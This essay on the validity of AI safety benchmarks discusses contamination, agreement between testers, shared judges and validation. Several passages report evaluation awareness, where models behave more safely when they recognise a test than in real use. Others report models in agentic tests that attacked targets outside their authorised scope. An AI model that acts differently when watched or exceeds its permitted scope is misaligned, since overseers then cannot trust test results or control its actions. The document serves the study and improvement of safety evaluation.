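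Outsiders can estimate how many of AILuminate's hidden prompts are faulty by checking its practice set, since both come from the same pool. If reviewers checked 300 random practice prompts and found 15 faulty ones, the share of faulty prompts in the hidden set would probably be between 3% and 8%. They couldn't tell which hidden prompts were faulty or which models' scores the faulty prompts had lowered. To find out, organisers could let independent reviewers read the hidden set under a confidentiality agreement, but they would have to trust a few more people with it.

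Rotation also lets outsiders check prompts after organisers retire them. Organisers can remove any dangerous details from a retired prompt and publish it, and outsiders can then look for faults in the scores that depended on it. This check comes late, and developers could train on the retired prompts and learn the style of those still in use. Organisers should therefore publish only a random sample of retired prompts and make sure that new prompts aren't just rewordings of old ones.

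## What agreement between testers shows when models have seen the test

Most safety benchmarks are public, so several testers can run the same prompts on the same model and get almost the same violation rate. If the model has learned from those prompts, all the testers will be wrong by about the same amount, and comparing their results won't reveal the error.

### An error that every tester shares

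A tester's result has four parts:

result = true violation rate + shared error + tester's own error + noise

The true violation rate here is the rate on prompts of the same kind that the model has never seen. The shared error is anything that shifts the result equally for every tester of that model. The tester's own error comes from its software, settings or judge, and noise is the variation between repeated runs. Subtracting tester B's result from tester A's gives:

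A − B = (A's own error − B's own error) + (A's noise − B's noise)

The true rate and the shared error cancel out, so a comparison between testers can measure only the last two parts of the result.

Suppose a model breaks the standard on 8% of unseen prompts but only 2% of prompts it was trained on. Three testers run the same 1,000 prompts it was trained on and report violation rates of 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.1%. With a consensus value of 2.0% and an allowed spread of 1.5 points, every tester's z-score is within 0.1 of zero, so all three pass easily.

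More testers would make the wrong answer look more certain. ISO's formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 2.2% around the consensus of these three results. With 30 testers and the same spread, the interval would narrow to 1.93% to 2.07%, still about 6 points below the true rate.

Partial leaks are just as hard to see. If half the prompts have leaked, the model violates on 2% of one half and 8% of the other, which averages 5%:

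| Prompts leaked | Three testers' results | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9%, 8.0%, 8.1% | 0 |
| Half | 4.9%, 5.0%, 5.1% | −3 points |
| All | 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% | −6 points |

The testers agree equally well in every row. If they knew which half of the test had leaked, they could find the problem at once by comparing the two halves, but they can't see it from the average.

In the first joint exercise of the AI safety institutes, three institutes agreed, after corrections, to within 1.6 points on Llama 3.1 405B's score on the mathematics test GSM8K. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, notes that scores drop significantly on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K's, which probably means that models have learned from the original questions. This doesn't show that Llama 3.1 405B learned from them, but if it did, the three institutes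 would have agreed just as closely.

### Agreement as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Here it is:

chance of agreement if the model is uncontaminated / chance of agreement if it is contaminated

The results of 1.9%, 2.0% and 2.1% could have come from a safe model that violates on 2% of all such prompts, seen or unseen, or from the contaminated model with a true rate of 8%. Careful testers would agree equally often on either model, say 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1. Someone who put the chance of contamination at 30% before the test should still put it at 30% afterwards.

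Testing with fresh prompts gives much stronger evidence about contamination than agreement between testers does. Suppose the gap between scores on leaked and fresh prompts would be under 2 points for 95% of uncontaminated models but only 20% of contaminated ones. A gap that small would then be 4.75 times as likely if the model were uncontaminated, and finding one would lower a 30% probability of contamination to about 8%.

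The ratio for agreement can differ from 1 if contamination changes how much results vary between testers. For example, a model might refuse a memorised prompt only when the surrounding wording is familiar, so testers using different instructions would get different refusal rates. Disagreement would then be a clue to contamination. A protocol that fixes the instructions removes this clue and makes a contaminated model more likely to get consistent results.

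### Benchmarks that share prompts or scoring

Confirming a result with a second benchmark helps only if that benchmark doesn't contain the same error, and many benchmarks borrow material from each other. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from existing ones, and 7.7% took all their tasks from another benchmark.

Suppose two benchmarks have 500 prompts each and share 300 of them, all of which have leaked. With the rates above, the model would score 4.4% on both. The true rate is 8%, but the matching scores would look like independent confirmation of the lower figure. Testers should look for duplicates and paraphrases across the benchmarks and compare results on the 200 prompts unique to each, where the model would violate on about 8%.

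Judges can cause the same problem without any leak. If three testers use judges from one model family, and all three judges mark harmful instructions as safe when they come with a disclaimer, the testers could agree on a harmful response rate of 4% when the true rate is 8%. Using judges from different families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Scoring benchmarks in the same way can make them look alike even when they cover different subjects. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped four benchmarks that were saturated and four with formatting problems. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they then estimated how much of the similarity came from sharing a subject and how much from sharing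 a form of scoring.

When benchmarks were divided into three forms (multiple-choice, free text with an exact answer, and free text judged by a language model), sharing a form and sharing a subject both had an effect, but the effect of form was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). When benchmarks were divided only into judge-scored and all others, the effect of sharing a scoring method rose to 0.526 and the effect of sharing a subject disappeared. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the judge-scored refusal benchmarks.

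This evidence comes from comparing existing benchmarks, which differ in many ways besides scoring. An experiment would keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the judge. Still, the evidence gives testers a good reason not to treat two judge-scored benchmarks, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, as independent.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could also produce a shared error. If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, all testers whose prompts it recognises as tests will report a compliance rate that is too low, even if the model has never seen those prompts before.

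*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 37 open models could tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best model had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score by 0.05 to 0.17, much more than making the model larger did.

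Some of these models were probably recognising the format of benchmark questions. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format and purpose of prompts separately, the best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. A benchmark whose prompts look like ordinary messages would therefore be harder for these models to recognise.

A model's activations may also contain information about being tested, even when the model doesn't mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open models and detected test conditions in all of them, with a best AUROC above 0.7. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from every stage of training, the signal was already present after pre-training, became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed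 stable. These results don't show that the signal affects the models' behaviour.

Developers of leading models also report that their models show awareness of being tested, but their measures are hard to compare. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog post on that model's release document, reports that one measure showed more awareness than in recent models and another showed less. Anthropic thought the second measure was wrong.

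OpenAI counts cases in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra much more often mentioned being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, so a count based on that reasoning may miss many cases. A low count for a future model could mean that it recognises fewer tests or that it writes less about them.

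### Whether awareness changes the results

The important question for a safety score is whether awareness changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The averages for 35 models were:

| Added sentence | Models complied with the harmful request |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

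Mentioning a grader made the models more cautious, as expected if evaluation awareness affects their behavior. But telling them that the situation was real made them slightly more cautious still. If the models behaved well mainly in response to signs of grading, this second statement should have made them less cautious. Both statements may simply signal that the request is serious, or insisting that a situation is real may make it seem like a test.

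These averages don't establish Nayan and colleagues' claim that test results make models look safer than they are in use. The effects on individual models were much larger. One of the two sentences cut compliance by as much as 44.3 points, and calling the situation hypothetical raised it by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. Of 140 combinations of model and wording, 21 showed a significant change when a language model judged the responses, and one did when a keyword rule judged them.

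The headline figure from another of their experiments overstates the effect. Across 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model refused outright 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of those presented as hypothetical. Compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so whether the model counted as less safe depended on how the judge treated those answers.

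Researchers can also suppress the model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activations, a technique called steering. This avoids adding a sentence that might have other effects. *Claude Opus 4.6* by thezvi, another post on a release document, describes how Anthropic tried steering on that model. Some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, became modestly more common, while other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model may help with misuse more often in real use than in its tests.

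Anthropic also gave another explanation. Assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and the model may do this with real users too. In that case, suppressing the awareness would remove a working safeguard, and the ordinary test result would be right. To find out, Anthropic could check whether the same internal signal appears when real people try to misuse the model.

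In experiments so far, models often detect signs of a test, and this sometimes changes their safety results. The size and even the direction of the change depend on the model and the wording, so testers can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount for awareness. The experiments do not establish the broader claim by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

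### What agreement does rule out

Even when models have seen the test, agreement between testers largely rules out mistakes that the testers make separately. If each of three testers independently has a 10% chance of a serious fault, the chance that all three have one is 0.1%, and three separate faults would rarely produce the same wrong score. The institutes found the GSM8K faults because their scores disagreed.

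It isn't true of mistakes the testers share, such as the wrong file name in one InterCode puzzle or a software package that misreads answers for everyone who uses it.

Agreement between testers who use separate software is useful even when the model is contaminated. It confirms that the model violates on about 2% of those prompts under that protocol. If a later test with fresh prompts gives 8%, the testers can be fairly sure that a bug in the first test didn't cause the gap, and they can look for contamination or a difference in difficulty.

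### Whether rankings survive

Another reply is that people mostly use scores to compare models. If every model has learned from the same public prompts, all the scores will be too low, but the order might still be right. Suppose model M violates on 8% of unseen prompts and model N on 12%, and contamination removes some share of each model's violations:

| | Model M | Model N | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
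| Unseen prompts | 8% | 12% | M |
| Contamination removes 75% of violations from both | 2% | 3% | M |
| Contamination removes 60% from M and 75% from N | 3.2% | 3.0% | N |
| Contamination removes 75% from N only | 8% | 3% | N |

The reply is right about the second row, but contamination greatly weakens even that comparison. With 1,000 unseen prompts per model, the gap of 4 points is about three standard errors. After equal contamination, the gap is 1 point, or 1.4 standard errors, which is too small for a reader to be confident that M is safer. A regulator with a 5% limit would also pass both models, although both exceed that limit on unseen prompts.

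The third row shows that a small difference in how the two models respond to contamination can reverse their ranking. They are unlikely to respond equally, because developers train on different data and remove test prompts with different methods. A model that predates the benchmark can't have learned from it at all.

The available evidence also points to unequal effects. In Young's tests of guardrails, Qwen3Guard caught more of the harmful public prompts than WildGuard but fewer of the new ones. The new prompts used a different kind of attack, so the reversal may not be due to contamination, but it shows that rankings on public and new prompts can differ. Nayan and colleagues found a wide range of effects, which suggests that evaluation awareness is also too uneven to cancel out reliably.

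Safety rankings sometimes stay the same when a model's awareness of being tested is suppressed. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary, reports that its rate of misbehaviour was still below the ordinary rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is good evidence that awareness alone didn't explain Mythos Preview's lead over the two older models. But it covers only three models from one developer, and the lead was larger than the effect of the suppression.

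Anyone who wants to rely on a ranking can test it by running the models near the top on a few hundred fresh prompts and checking whether the order holds. If M and N swap places, readers shouldn't rely on the public ranking for either model.

### Agreement between different methods

Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests because they couldn't observe traits directly to check the tests. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits with several methods. If the tests are valid, scores for the same trait from different methods should agree more than scores for different traits from the same method. If they agree less, the results mostly reflect the method.

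For safety, the traits might be willingness to help with crimes and social bias, and the methods might be direct requests with a judge, multiple-choice questions and tasks for an agent. This design helps with contamination because each method has its own errors, which are shared by the tests that use it. Prompts leaked from a multiple-choice test won't usually lower the violation rate in an unrelated agent task by the same amount. If the same model scores as safer under both methods, contamination of one test is a less likely explanation.

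Desai and colleagues adapted this design to AI benchmarks and found that benchmarks that supposedly measured the same kind of safety often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks correlated with each other much more strongly, but reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with other reasoning tests.

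A second analysis used the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them once with a single ability score per model and once with a separate score for each benchmark. Separate scores raised AUROC by an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks on the same subject, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks. A single safety score therefore loses more information about a model than a single capability score.

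These weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because bias against women in hiring advice and bias against old people in jokes may be separate problems. Desai and colleagues make this point. They also had to group the benchmarks by subject, because the documentation for many of them doesn't clearly define what they measure. Still, a developer who reports one bias score has little basis for predicting how the model would do on another bias benchmark.

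The accuracy score of the social-bias benchmark BBQ is an example. In one typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Testers who agree on a model's BBQ accuracy may therefore be agreeing mostly about how well it reasons. According to the study, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial models' release documents.

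Other benchmarks passed the same check. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, produced model rankings much closer to those of other over-refusal tests than to those of any of the three kinds of capability test. Refusal and over-refusal scores were strongly negatively correlated, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found.

Tests by different organisations can also disagree in ways that repeating either test would not reveal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra attacked targets outside the task without being asked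 in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

So Astra looks safer in one test and less safe in the other. This may be partly because the institute counted completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking. The institute also ran the model with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. Even so, ten laboratories could repeat OpenAI's test and all get 0% for Astra without learning that it would leave its authorised scope in other situations. OpenAI warned in the system card that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, and named evaluation awareness as one limitation.

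Developers can build some variety into their own tests. In one jailbreak test of Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce training data. In another, it used attackers that adapt over several turns and were quite different from those in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both. These results are better evidence than a high score on familiar attacks, although OpenAI designed, ran and graded the tests itself.

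### How often benchmarks come with evidence of validity

Bean and colleagues give the broadest picture of what benchmark authors check. They started with 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then chose and reviewed the final 445. Each article introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

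| What the article included | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes authors who only argued that their design reflected what users want. More than two thirds of the articles had no comparison with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison most relevant to safety. Definitions were also a problem, since almost half of those given were for contested concepts. The reviewers mention harmlessness as an example.

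Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review were about alignment, so its figures may not hold for safety benchmarks. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 in a sample of 46. Small differences between the percentages therefore mean little, but the lack of realistic comparisons is too large for reviewer disagreement to explain.

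Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface" of the validation that psychologists would require. Before a score is used to support an important safety claim, they ask for evidence that it agrees with other measures of the same property and that it predicts how models behave later.

### Observed behaviour in use

The strongest evidence for a safety score would be that it matches how the model behaves with real users. A developer could draw a random sample of conversations, find the harmful requests in it and have people grade the responses by the benchmark's written standard. Suppose the sample contains 500 harmful requests and the model gives 40 unsafe responses. The unsafe response rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 11%, so a benchmark result of 2% would be a poor guide to the model's behavior in real use.

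The comparison has to use only the harmful requests. If these make up one in a thousand conversations, a model that complied with all of them would still have a violation rate of only 0.1% over all conversations, which would look excellent next to any benchmark score. The developer also has to find the harmful requests without relying on the model's refusals, because a search based on refusals would miss the requests that the model failed to refuse.

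OpenAI has published partial evidence. It ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks in a simulation, and its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as it did for Sol. The tasks came from real work, so they are less likely than an invented scenario to look like a test. But they cover only programming at one company, and the result depends on what the monitor can detect.

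OpenAI's benchmarks built from real conversations are less suitable for this purpose. OpenAI chose difficult cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. This choice also favours new models. If an older model failed some of the cases by bad luck, an equally safe new model would do better on them. A random sample would avoid this problem.

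Evidence from use also has gaps, because serious misuse is rare, a developer may not notice it, and people who succeed have no reason to report it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test's settings. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, so he doesn't regard test findings as worthless.

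Outsiders can judge such comparisons only if developers publish enough detail. Cotra argues that companies and outside evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own view. Developers can't publish private conversations, but they could release the sampling method, the grading rules and the violation rate for each category of harm. They should also avoid using the sampled conversations to train models or choose between model versions.
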